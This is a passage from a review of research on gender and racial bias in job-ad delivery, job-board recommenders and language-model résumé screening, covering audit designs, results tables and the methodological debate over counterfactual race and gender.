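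Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same advertisement twice, once with a housing label to switch the system on and once without. They used products that the law does not require advertisers to label, including a hair product, golf and insurance. In all 18 race comparisons, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Gender variance was already under 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons, so the test gave little evidence about the system's effect on gender variance.

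They could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery of the advertisements with the system switched on. Their result therefore shows that the system makes audiences more alike, but the test would not detect a problem if all of those audiences were off target by the same amount.

Switching on Meta's system cut the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six hair-product tests, both groups being compared saw the advertisement less. Splitting the budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men reached more people in every group than the system did.

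The settlement's measure also has gaps. It counts views, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also gives every advertisement equal weight, whatever its size. In a sample of political advertisements, leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 79% of all views. Upturn (2025), a civil-rights group, adds that the system does not cover disability, national origin or combinations such as race and gender.

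The evidence for employment is discouraging but thin. When the researchers ran the hair-product advertisement with an employment label, Black users made up 55% to 60% of its audience, compared with 43% to 44% with a housing label and 60% to 65% with no label. Meta has no legal targets to meet for employment, which may explain the difference. The researchers tested only this product, and only for race. They did not rerun the advertisements for drivers or engineers, so it is unknown whether the system would close the gender gaps of 2021. The Justice Department announced that court oversight of the housing system would last until June 27, 2026.

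### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

European regulators have acted on simpler evidence. Global Witness, a British campaign group, placed real job advertisements on Facebook in six countries. Ekklesia, a British news site, reported that men made up 90.9% of the people who saw the advertisements for mechanics, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw the advertisements for preschool teachers. These are different occupations, so Meta could have argued that the audiences differed because of who was qualified for each job.

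In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights nevertheless found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the institute held that the research created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The burden of explaining the gap had shifted to Meta, as it does to the company in American disparate-impact cases. The firm says the institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its software for stereotyping and counteract it.

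Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the complainants, told the news agency Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026 that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its software uses gender, along with age, interests and location. The institute did not find age discrimination, although Global Witness's tests had also shown differences by age.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion about gender on October 10, 2025, and gave Meta three months to say what it would do. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options, according to a report on LexisNexis.

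## Identical job seekers on four Chinese job boards

*Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Kuhn, 2025) measured how job seekers' gender changes the vacancies they see on China's four largest job boards, which together have over 100 million active job seekers a month. Each board has a recommender system, software that picks a personal list of vacancies for every user. Zhang and Kuhn ran a paired audit of these systems using job seekers they made up.

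All four boards require users to declare themselves male or female. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, employer, experience, pay and city, but one was declared male and had a common male name, and the other was declared female and had a common female name. "Gender" in the results therefore means the declared gender and the name together, a form of perceived gender.

On each board, Zhang and Kuhn chose 35 job types, most of them combinations of an industry and an occupation, such as accountants in wholesale trade. The types ranged from couriers to sales directors, and some were mostly male, some mostly female and some balanced. For each type, in each of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou, they created a younger pair of profiles with three years of experience and an older pair with 13, for a total of 35 × 4 × 4 = 560 profiles per board and 2,240 in all. Every invented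 worker already had a job of the chosen type and was looking for another in the same city. Between July 2020 and April 2021, the profiles received 177,320 recommendations for 81,231 different advertisements.

### Small gaps between lists that mostly match

The two profiles in a pair shared 87.6% of their advertisements. The order varied more, and the two lists had the same advertisement in only 39% of positions.

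Zhang and Kuhn compared the advertisements that only the man saw with those that only the woman saw. They then multiplied the result by 12.4%, the share of advertisements that differed, to get the gap across all the advertisements the profiles saw. For pay, this reduces the gap from 1.54% to about 0.2%.

| Women's advertisements compared with men's | Advertisements only one profile saw | All advertisements |
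|---|---|---|
| Posted pay | 1.5% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Experience required | 7.2% less | 0.9% less |
| Chance that the employer has 1,000 or more workers | 7.2% lower | about 1% lower |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 more |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 less |

A standard deviation measures how much advertisements typically differ from the average one. The pay gap across all advertisements is about 390 yuan a year, on average pay of about 206,000. The columns give very different impressions. The abstract of an earlier version, Zhang and Kuhn (2024), gave the 0.58, while the 2025 abstract gives 0.07.

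To measure wording, the researchers scored each of the 172 most common words and phrases in the advertisements by how many of four sources classed it as female. The sources were published word lists, a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a survey in China and ChatGPT. "Patient" and "assist" scored 4, "administrative" 3 and "careful" 2, so an advertisement with all four words has a score of 13, compared with an average of about 6. They scored male wording the same way. A word they translate as "figure", which refers to looks, appeared 18 percentage points more often in the advertisements that only women saw, and "leadership" appeared 5 points more often in those that only men saw.

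The 0.58 is probably somewhat too high. Zhang and Kuhn counted only the 58 words that differed significantly between men's and women's advertisements in the same data, which tends to enlarge the gap. With all 172 words, the gap was 0.41, or 0.05 across all advertisements. Their results for the second board also show significantly less male wording in men's advertisements, although they write that men's advertisements contained more on all four boards.

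Among the advertisements that only one profile saw, the jobs shown to men paid 3,118 yuan more than those shown to women. They also asked for more experience and came from larger firms, and from these two differences alone Zhang and Kuhn predicted a gap of 3,901 yuan. Controlling for these two mediators would therefore leave no pay gap to attribute to gender, even though the profiles differed only in gender.

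### What information the boards had in each round

A recommender can use the content of a job seeker's profile, the job seeker's behavior, and recruiters' responses to the profile. Zhang and Kuhn separated the effects of these by recording recommendations at times when only some of the information existed.

In Round 0, the researchers made the two profiles in a pair public at the same moment and immediately saved up to 100 recommendations for each. Two weeks later they saved each profile's top ten, applied to all ten jobs, refreshed the page and saved the new top ten. They did this three times at two-week intervals, submitting 30 applications from each profile.

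| Round | What had happened since the previous list | Share of the top ten that only one profile saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Profile published | 9.7% |
| 1.1 | Two weeks in which recruiters could find the profile | 12.2% |
| 1.2 | Ten applications, seconds earlier | 12.9% |
| 2.1 | Two more weeks | 14.0% |
| 2.2 | Ten applications, seconds earlier | 15.2% |
| 3.1 | Two more weeks | 16.4% |
| 3.2 | Ten applications, seconds earlier | 17.6% |

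In Round 0 the profiles had no history and recruiters had not seen them. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, because a recommender has little information about a new user. This helps an auditor, since the boards had only the information the researchers had typed in about these users.

A board can show different lists to a man and a woman with otherwise identical profiles without using their gender. It may deliberately spread similar applicants across vacancies so that no employer is swamped, and the available jobs may change between requests. Zhang and Kuhn had no pairs of identical men or identical women, so they could not tell how much of the 9.7% would have appeared without any difference in gender.

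Random variation would favour men and women equally often, but the differences in Round 0 had a consistent direction. The advertisements that only women saw had 0.55 standard deviations more female wording (standard error 0.03) and asked for 0.17 fewer years of experience. Since the profiles in a pair differed only in declared gender and name, the boards must have used one or the other. Zhang and Kuhn think declared gender is more likely, because it is precise and easy to use. China permits recommenders to use it, although explicit requests for men or women in job advertisements are now effectively banned. The pay gap in Round 0 was 2,389 yuan (standard error 2,502), so the evidence on pay depends on the later rounds.

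Boards can use gender in several ways without matching it to the text of an advertisement. For example, a board could find existing users who resemble the new one, including in gender, and recommend the jobs those users applied for. It could also train its matching software on years of applications and recruiters' clicks. Zhang and Kuhn count these methods as content, because the new user has not yet done anything. Their Round 0 result therefore shows that the boards use gender, but gender may still matter because of other people's recorded behaviour.

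Between Round 0 and Round 1.1, the profiles were inactive, but recruiters could search for and open them. The share of advertisements shown to only one profile rose by 2.4 percentage points, the largest jump in the experiment. Pairs that recruiters viewed more often also had more differences in their next lists. This suggests that the boards respond to recruiters, but the evidence is not conclusive, because pairs in busy occupations may get both more views and more varied lists. When Zhang and Kuhn compared pairs within the same job type and board, the association fell by about 40%.

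Rounds 1.1 and 1.2 were seconds apart, so recruiters had no time to react to the applications. Averaged over the three rounds, the share of advertisements that only one profile saw rose by 1.1 percentage points after the applications. None of the gaps in pay, experience, firm size or wording grew measurably, so applying changed which jobs the boards recommended without clearly making the recommendations more stereotyped.

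Zhang and Kuhn conclude that content accounts for essentially all of the gaps. This is true of the advertisements that only one profile saw, whose gap in female wording was 0.55 in Round 0 and 0.58 overall. But across all advertisements, the gap rose from just over 0.04 standard deviations in Round 0 to over 0.10 in Round 3.2, because more of the advertisements differed between the profiles. By that measure, more than half of the final gap arose after Round 0, from recruiters' reactions, the profiles' own applications or both.

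### What fixing the occupation leaves out

Both profiles in a pair asked for the same kind of job, so the experiment measures the direct effect of perceived gender within an occupation. It could not show whether a board steers women out of engineering and into administration, because every profile already named an occupation. The recommendations mostly matched that occupation. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity between recommended job titles and the requested occupation averaged 71, compared with 39 for randomly matched titles and occupations.

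A French study gives some idea of what holding occupation fixed leaves out. In *Fairness in job recommendations*, Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023) used records of real job seekers to test a recommender developed with France's public employment service, which was not using it for live recommendations. Although its designers had trained it on past hires without giving it gender, the top job it recommended to women paid 2.3% less on average than the one it recommended to men, more than ten times the gap in China. The women's top job also had 2.9 fewer working hours a week and was half a kilometre closer to home.

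These women and men were looking for different jobs. All the gaps shrank, but did not vanish, when the researchers compared people with similar qualifications and search criteria. However, the hours and pay people search for may be mediators, like the asking wages on the freelancing platform.

The French researchers also had to deal with poor overlap between men and women. A model could predict a person's gender from their education, experience and search criteria with about 88% accuracy, so many women had no male counterpart. The researchers kept only people whose predicted chance of being a woman was between 5% and 95%. Zhang and Kuhn had complete overlap because they created a male twin for every fictitious woman. This made their experiment less realistic, since some of the twins, such as men applying to be receptionists, may be rare on the real boards.

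Withholding gender also has drawbacks. Bied and colleagues adjusted the French recommender so that it could not easily reconstruct gender from other information. This reduced the differences between men's and women's recommendations, but it also made the system worse at identifying the jobs people went on to get, especially for women. Zhang and Kuhn describe a similar dilemma. Their profiles stated no preference about overtime or travel, so a board that uses gender is in effect guessing those preferences. This saves time for a woman who wants regular hours but hides good jobs from one who would rather travel. They suggest that boards ask users directly.

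### New profiles and diverging histories

The invented profiles contained only the information the boards required, and none was more than a few weeks old when Zhang and Kuhn saved its last recommendations. Real users may have years of clicks, searches and applications. They applied to whatever jobs were in the top ten, so the male and female profiles behaved alike, but few people search this way. Zhang and Kuhn point out that a woman might get fewer stereotyped recommendations if she ignored them and more if she preferred such jobs.

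The profiles in each pair also did not stay identical. In Round 1.1, about 12% of the advertisements differed within a pair, so the man and the woman applied to slightly different jobs. After that, their application records differed, as did the recruiters who had seen their profiles. The later gaps therefore measure the total effect of gender for someone who always follows the board's advice, including the effect through the person's own application history. Comparing only pairs with the same history would control for this mediator.

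The results may also be out of date. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) explains that hiring software increasingly ranks candidates and vacancies with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Any association between gender and occupation in those numbers affects the ranking. Job seekers can also ask a chatbot for suggestions. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-5 suggested jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates. The job titles and industries did not differ significantly between men and women, but the adjectives describing the graduates did. With 12 profiles of each gender, however, the test could have detected only a large difference in titles.

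### When recorded choices come from recommendations

Studies of platform data often treat applications as evidence of what people want. Zhang and Kuhn warn that recommenders can make men and women appear to choose different jobs when they have simply been shown different ones. Suppose a board shows 100 jobs with long business trips to a group of men and 50 to an equally large group of women, and each group applies to one in five. The men make 20 applications and the women 10. A researcher with only the applications would conclude that women avoid travel, but one who also had the board's display records would see that both groups applied at the same rate.

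The wording of an advertisement also affects who applies. *Gender-Targeted Job Ads in the Recruitment Process*, a study of Chinese hiring, found that an explicit request for men reduced women's share of applicants by 15 percentage points, and a request for women raised it by 25. Subtler wording can matter too. In *The Gender of Opportunity*, Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) changed job titles on a German platform from the generic masculine to a gender-fair form, and women's applications in business and management rose by roughly 50%, with no fall in men's. So a board that shows women more stereotypically female advertisements may influence where they apply, even when the jobs are otherwise alike.

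Recommenders can then learn from the applications they helped to produce. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, note that designers typically optimise these systems to predict clicks, applications or hires, not to improve job seekers' welfare. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, hides candidates' names and genders from recruiters who search its database. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), the company trained its recommender on candidates' responses to jobs that recruiters had suggested to them, so the data contain no responses to jobs that nobody suggested.

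A simple model shows how much this feedback could enlarge a gap. Let t be the gap that a board creates from the profile alone, and let k be the fraction of the current gap that carries over into the next recommendations, because users follow the board and the board follows users. Then

next gap = t + k × current gap

If k is below 1, the gap settles at t/(1 − k). With t = 2 points and k = 0.5, it grows from 2 to 3 to 3.5 and settles at 4 points. With k = 0.9, it settles at 20 points, even though users' preferences never differed.

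Zhang and Kuhn's experiment tests this process with users who always comply. Over six weeks, the gap in female wording more than doubled, as feedback would predict. The gap in pay showed no significant trend, but its margin of error in later rounds was larger than the gap itself, so the experiment could have missed a doubling.

The boards' 0.2% pay gap cannot explain much by itself. On the American freelancing platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied, women applied for projects with expected pay about 23% lower than men's. If the boards' 0.2% applied there, feedback would need k = 0.99 to produce a gap that large, and nothing in the Chinese data suggests feedback that strong. With the French gap of 2.3%, k = 0.9 would be enough, but that figure partly reflects differences in what men and women said they were looking for.

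## Language models screening résumés that differ only in the name

On the Chinese job boards, Zhang and Kuhn could not stop recruiters and other users from influencing what the boards showed the two profiles in a pair. A language model, an AI system trained to predict text, is easier to test. A researcher can give it a résumé and a vacancy, ask whether to interview the applicant, and then ask again with only the name changed. This design comes from experiments on human employers.

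### Fictitious applicants and real employers

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known of these experiments, conducted in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, and they gained more from having a better résumé.

Kline, Rose and Walters reported a much larger experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. At each company they chose up to 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap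 of 2.1 percentage points.

Companies differed widely around this average. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Employers as a whole contacted men and women equally often, but the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, because some favoured men and others favoured women. The gaps varied little with the outside firm that ran a company's hiring website, so screening software probably did not cause the differences between companies.

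### The same test on fourteen models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had language models act as employers. They took 6,007 real entry-level American job postings, sampled to match the companies in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. This gave 24,024 usable pairs per model. They also compared men and women of the same race, which gave 48,048 pairs.

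The team instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero.

In most pairs, both candidates got the same answer, which says nothing about the gap. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, in which one candidate got a yes and the other a no. Let b be the number in which only the white-named candidate got a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. If race made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and the test measures how far they are from that:

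χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so χ² = 509²/1,396 = 186, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Only the pairs counted in b and c contribute to the gap in callback rates, which was (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

The table shows seven of the models. A positive number means the model favours white or male candidates, and a negative number means it favours Black or female ones. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

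| Model | Released | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

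None of the 13 models released since the start of 2024 significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, two favoured them by margins that are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models, and four had no measurable gap. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women.

Gao and colleagues write that the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is larger than the gap among human employers, which they give as 1.6 percentage points. But Kline and colleagues' main estimate for employers is 2.1 points, practically the same as the model's gap. The model's gap is smaller in proportion because it approved 91% of candidates. Its rate for Black names was about 98% of its rate for white names, compared with 92% among the employers. Claude 3 Haiku approved only 25% of candidates, so its 5.8-point gap means that it approved men at about 0.79 times the rate for women, just below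 the four-fifths threshold.

### What the fourteen models cannot show

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model how to behave after it has learned to predict text. In support, they note that models favouring Black candidates also tend to favour women. But this pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the race gap and the gender gap is about 0.31, and it drops to −0.07 when that model is excluded. The claim that bias changed direction after 2023 also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from that year.

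The team used the same instructions throughout, yet OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b approved 13% of candidates for callbacks in the race test and 45% in the gender test. This 32-point difference is far larger than any gap between groups, so something besides the names probably changed between the tests. Comparisons within each test are still fair if the change affected both members of a pair.

The race test for gpt-oss-120b also had 2,803 discordant pairs, 1,382 in one direction and 1,421 in the other. The average gap was therefore close to zero, but when the model approved at least one candidate in a pair, it rejected the other about 60% of the time. Because the pairs differed only in the name, either the name had an inconsistent effect or the model would have given different answers to the same résumé. Gao and colleagues did not ask the model the same question twice, so they could not tell which.

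The study used only entry-level postings and one set of instructions. An employer's hiring software, such as the product in the Workday lawsuit, would add its own instructions and rules. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the team switched off the step-by-step reasoning that normally comes before an answer. The newest model dates from April 2026, and many of the 14 models are smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' best models.

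Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple warnings against bias stopped working once they added realistic hiring details. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, with a gap in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points.

### Choosing between Mr. X and Ms. X

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, avoided names because names also carry information about social class. They took 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked six freely downloadable models which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview. They then asked again with the titles in the opposite order.

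| Model | Women chosen, first order | Women chosen, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

Within either order, gender and position are perfectly correlated, so the study design made position a confounder. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi describe Ministral as strongly biased towards men, but it almost always picked the candidate in one particular position. Averaged over both orders, it had no preference for either gender. The two also write in the abstract that most of the models tend to favour men, although three of the six chose the woman more often even in the first order.

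The researchers did most of their analysis on Llama-3.1, whose answers hardly depended on the order. It chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of jobs in personal care. Across broad occupational groups, its choices correlated at 0.84 with employers' requests for women, which appeared in only about 1% of the advertisements. The jobs for which it chose a woman paid about 3% less, but this difference vanished when the researchers compared similar jobs in the same occupation, so the lower pay came from the kind of work, as it did on the freelancing platform.

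The same model, Llama-3.1-8B, slightly favoured women in the test by Gao and colleagues. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues selected postings by words such as "assistant" and "coordinator", while the Indian advertisements covered a wider range of work. If a model favours women for some jobs and men for others, the average gap depends on how many of each the researchers include. Another possible reason is that the Indian test had no résumés. The two candidates were equal by definition, so the model could base its choice only on gender and the job description.

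The personality assigned to the model also affected its choices. When the researchers told Llama-3.1 to behave like a disagreeable person, it chose the woman 11% of the time and often refused to choose. When they told it to be open to new experiences, it chose her 95% of the time.

### Names, pronouns and descriptive words

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used a third design in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, in which models estimated salaries. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. One résumé, for instance, appeared as that of Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as that of Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five models each assessed every version twice, once in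 the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

The male version had the higher average estimate for all five models in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the two versions also differ in their descriptive words, and an employer could reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager. In a smaller experiment on 300 résumés, the team combined each set of names, titles and pronouns with each set of descriptive words, which gave four versions, including a woman with the "male" words and a man with the "female" words. This separated the effect of the name from the effect of the wording, and the two add up to the combined gap. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter.

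| Model | Effect of a man's name, title and pronouns | Effect of "male" descriptive words | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In the senior expert role, the name, title and pronouns still had a significant effect only for Llama (+1.99%), while the words raised the estimate for all four models.

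GPT-4o-mini favoured women in the yes-or-no test and men in the main salary test, but its salary estimates no longer favour men once the wording is the same for both. The DeepSeek results are harder to reconcile, because a man's name raised the salary estimate by about 1.5%, yet a DeepSeek model approved women more often than men for interviews. The two studies may have used different versions. Both results could also hold for the same model, which might be more willing to interview a woman but still predict, from what it has learned about the labour market, that she will earn less.

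Keita and colleagues also asked for lists of suitable jobs. For GPT-4o-mini, they measured how much the lists varied when the question stayed the same, which Zhang and Kuhn's pairs could not show. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, two answers to the same question had an overlap of 0.517, and the answers for a man and a woman had an overlap of 0.527. The lists for a man and a woman therefore differed no more than two answers to the same question did, though the check used only eight résumés.

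### Large changes behind a small average

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked at this variation on a much larger scale. They asked four models for nearly a million short summaries of invented résumés, varying the name across eight groups defined by race and gender. Each summary had to include three sentences reporting the applicant's experience and a fourth explaining how well the applicant fitted the job. The researchers requested every summary twice so they could compare the effect of changing the name with the effect of asking again.

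On average the names made almost no difference. The summaries differed between groups by less than one word in length and by less than 0.01 in how positive they sounded, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a few summaries changed a lot, mostly in the fourth sentence. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, a Llama model mentioned "the ability to direct staff" when the résumé had an Asian woman's name, but only "staff management" when it had a Black man's name.

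The researchers then had a model score the applicants from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini read the résumés directly, 5.4% of applicants had scores that differed by two points or more across the eight names. The share was 5.9% when it read the full summary and 14.0% when it read only the summary's fourth sentence. So the unstable sentence affects scores most when the model reads it without the rest of the summary.

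These results are also weak evidence of bias by race or gender. When a new name caused an unusually large change in the fourth sentence, asking again with the same name also did so 72% to 88% of the time. No group was consistently better or worse off when the scoring model was given only that sentence. Nghiem and colleagues argue that this instability is still harmful, because an applicant may lose a job for no reason, and that a test of group averages would miss it. A company could find many of the unstable cases by asking the same question twice and having a person review applicants who get conflicting answers.

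### What else a name tells the reader

A name also suggests a person's age, social class and family origin. Changing it may therefore change several signals at once, even when names are assigned to résumés at random.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the condition for avoiding this. Let Z be the version of the text that a reader sees, for example with a man's name (0) or a woman's name (1), and let B be the reader's beliefs about the applicant's other characteristics. The versions are information equivalent if, for every reader,

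B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

They expect this to fail often, because readers use what the text says to guess what it leaves out. Their main example is an experiment on support for military action against a foreign country. When the text calls the country a democracy, readers become more likely to think it is in Europe, so the experiment mixes the effect of democracy with the effect of location. A well-informed reader's guesses will follow real-world correlations, so the experiment can reproduce the confounding it was supposed to remove.

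The invented marketplace from the first section shows how. Suppose researchers randomly assign names to profiles but leave out the occupation. A reader who knows that 80% of men and 20% of women on the platform are developers, and who wants to shortlist developers 40% of the time and translators 10% of the time, would calculate

man's name: 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 10% = 34%

woman's name: 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 10% = 16%

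The 18-point gap reappears even though the names were random and the reader has no preference between a man and a woman in the same job. Adding the occupation to every profile removes the gap. Language models are trained on text in which gender and occupation are correlated, so they may well infer occupation from a name in a similar way.

Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies. Telling people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not work. Stating background details worked for those details and closely related ones. Describing a situation in which the attribute came about by chance reduced the problem for all background beliefs, though it is hard to imagine a natural way to do this with an applicant's gender. They also recommend placebo tests, in which researchers ask what readers believe about characteristics the attribute should not affect. An auditor could ask a model to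 guess each applicant's age or parents' income and check whether the guesses differ between the groups.

These guesses spoil a résumé experiment for some research questions but not others. An employer who rejects women because he assumes they have less experience is still treating them differently because of their sex. Kline and colleagues expect courts to regard such assumptions about productivity as a pretext. But a researcher who wants to know whether readers are reacting to race or to social class needs to separate the two effects.

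### One name or many

With only one name per group, the effect of race is impossible to distinguish from the effect of the particular names. Suppose the callback rate for each name typically differs from its group's average by 2 points, for reasons unrelated to the group, such as a famous namesake. With one Black name and one white name, the typical error in the gap would be 2 × √(1 + 1) = 2.8 points, more than the gap that Kline and colleagues found. Sending the same two names to more employers would not reduce this error. With 19 names in each group, it would be 2 × √(1/19 + 1/19) = 0.65 points.

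Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and gender and added surnames to make about 500 full names per combination. They estimated a contact rate for each first name, and within each combination the rates differed no more than chance could explain. The families that choose these names differ in typical income and education, so the rates should have differed more if employers had reacted strongly to social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan likewise found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names.

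Both results concern human employers, and a language model might react differently. Gao and colleagues drew on the same lists of names, but they calculated their margins of error by resampling job postings, not names. Those margins don't account for how the results might vary with a different choice of names, which could matter for gaps of less than half a point.

Using many names also cannot remove an association that all the names in a group share. If readers associate every distinctively Black name with a poorer neighbourhood, the average over 500 names will reflect that association too. Pairing names with other cues does not solve the problem either. Keita and colleagues added affiliations and languages to make each applicant's background clearer, so their comparisons between races also reflect those additions. In a check, four models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic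 versions at least 98% of the time but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

### Whether race or gender can change alone

Some critics think better names and more background details cannot solve the problem, because the experiment rests on a mistaken idea of what race and gender are. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the model in which researchers detect discrimination by changing the race of otherwise identical people. She argues that social practices and meanings make up the category of race, so one cannot change a person's race while keeping everything else the same.

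Many readers will assume that a woman with a three-year career break on her résumé spent it raising children, but they may suspect unemployment or illness if the résumé is a man's. Changing only the name can therefore change what readers infer about the candidate's history. Adding "raising children" to both résumés would remove that difference but introduce another, because people judge a man who stays at home with children differently from a woman who does.

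Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it, as "cruel" does. She argues that calling a decision discriminatory requires an account of the social meanings behind the category and a moral theory of what is fair given those meanings, neither of which a difference in callback rates provides.

The most common reply is that researchers only need to change the race or gender that the decision-maker perceives, not anyone's actual race or gender. Greiner and Rubin proposed this approach in 2011, and changing the name on a résumé does this. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), many people regard such experiments as the gold standard for detecting discrimination, and American law and several definitions of algorithmic fairness use the same causal idea.

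Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) challenge this reply. They observe that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment in the legal sense, and that it matters whether the two are the same because such studies can support or discredit claims in court. It is hard to decide what counts as part of perceiving race. If a recruiter sees a Black-sounding name and assumes the applicant went to a worse school, one researcher may count that assumption as part of the perception, while another may add the school's exam results to the résumé to remove it. The two experiments can give different answers, and researchers cannot tell from the data which one measured the effect of race.

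In a second reply, Sen and Wasow (2016) accept that race cannot change as a whole but treat it as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect, names and neighbourhood. Researchers can vary some of these one at a time. The experiment by Keita and colleagues on 300 résumés does something similar for gender by separating names and pronouns from descriptive words. A company could act on the result, for example by removing those descriptive words before a model reads the résumé.

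The critics can still object that someone has to decide which elements belong to the bundle. A 2019 article in the magazine Phenomenal World made a related point about methods that divide the effect of race into separate paths and count only the unfair ones as discrimination. These methods still start by switching race from white to Black at the top of a diagram.

The objection does not undermine the basic finding of a résumé experiment. If GPT-3.5-turbo approves more applicants when their names change from Black to white, the experiment has shown how the model behaves, and few people would defend that behavior, whatever their theory of race. The objection matters more when an experiment finds no gap. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a career break, whatever their name. An experiment that changes only names would find no gap, yet the model would reject more women than men if more women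 take breaks. An auditor can look for this by also varying the career break, although the experiment will not settle whether to call the result discrimination.

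## A language model scoring all combinations of freelancer attributes

Changing only the name on a résumé shows how much the name matters for that résumé, but not whether a woman's name hurts a beginner more than an expert, or how that effect compares with the effect of a missing skill. To study both questions, Hoffmann and colleagues varied ten attributes of invented freelancers at once and had a language model score the combinations.

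All five researchers work for Malt, the French company that runs the marketplace they studied. Malt had more than 700,000 registered freelancers in 2024, according to *Skill matching at scale* (2024). Clients can search for freelancers themselves or post a project and let Malt's recommender system contact suitable people. Malt's *Research That Powers the Future of Freelancing* lists a January 2026 paper on a ranking model that learns from a language model's judgments. The company uses these judgments to reduce biases in its historical data, but the ranking model could learn any biases the language model has.

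### Building the freelancers and the projects

The experiment covers full-stack developers in France, the largest segment of the marketplace. About 90% of them have male first names, so women and men with comparable profiles are hard to find in the real records. The researchers picked realistic values for each attribute from the platform's data and used every possible combination of them, which is called a full factorial design.

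| Attribute | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| First name | European female, European male, Arabic male | 3 |
| Skills | Same as the project requires, close substitute, distant | 3 |
| Experience | 1, 5 or 9 years | 3 |
| Daily rate | €300, €350, €400, €450 or €500 | 5 |
| Record on the platform | No projects, or 1 or 5 projects with five-star ratings, each with or without a badge | 5 |
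| Education | Bachelor's or master's degree | 2 |
| Working time | Full time or three days a week | 2 |
| Place of work | On site or remote | 2 |
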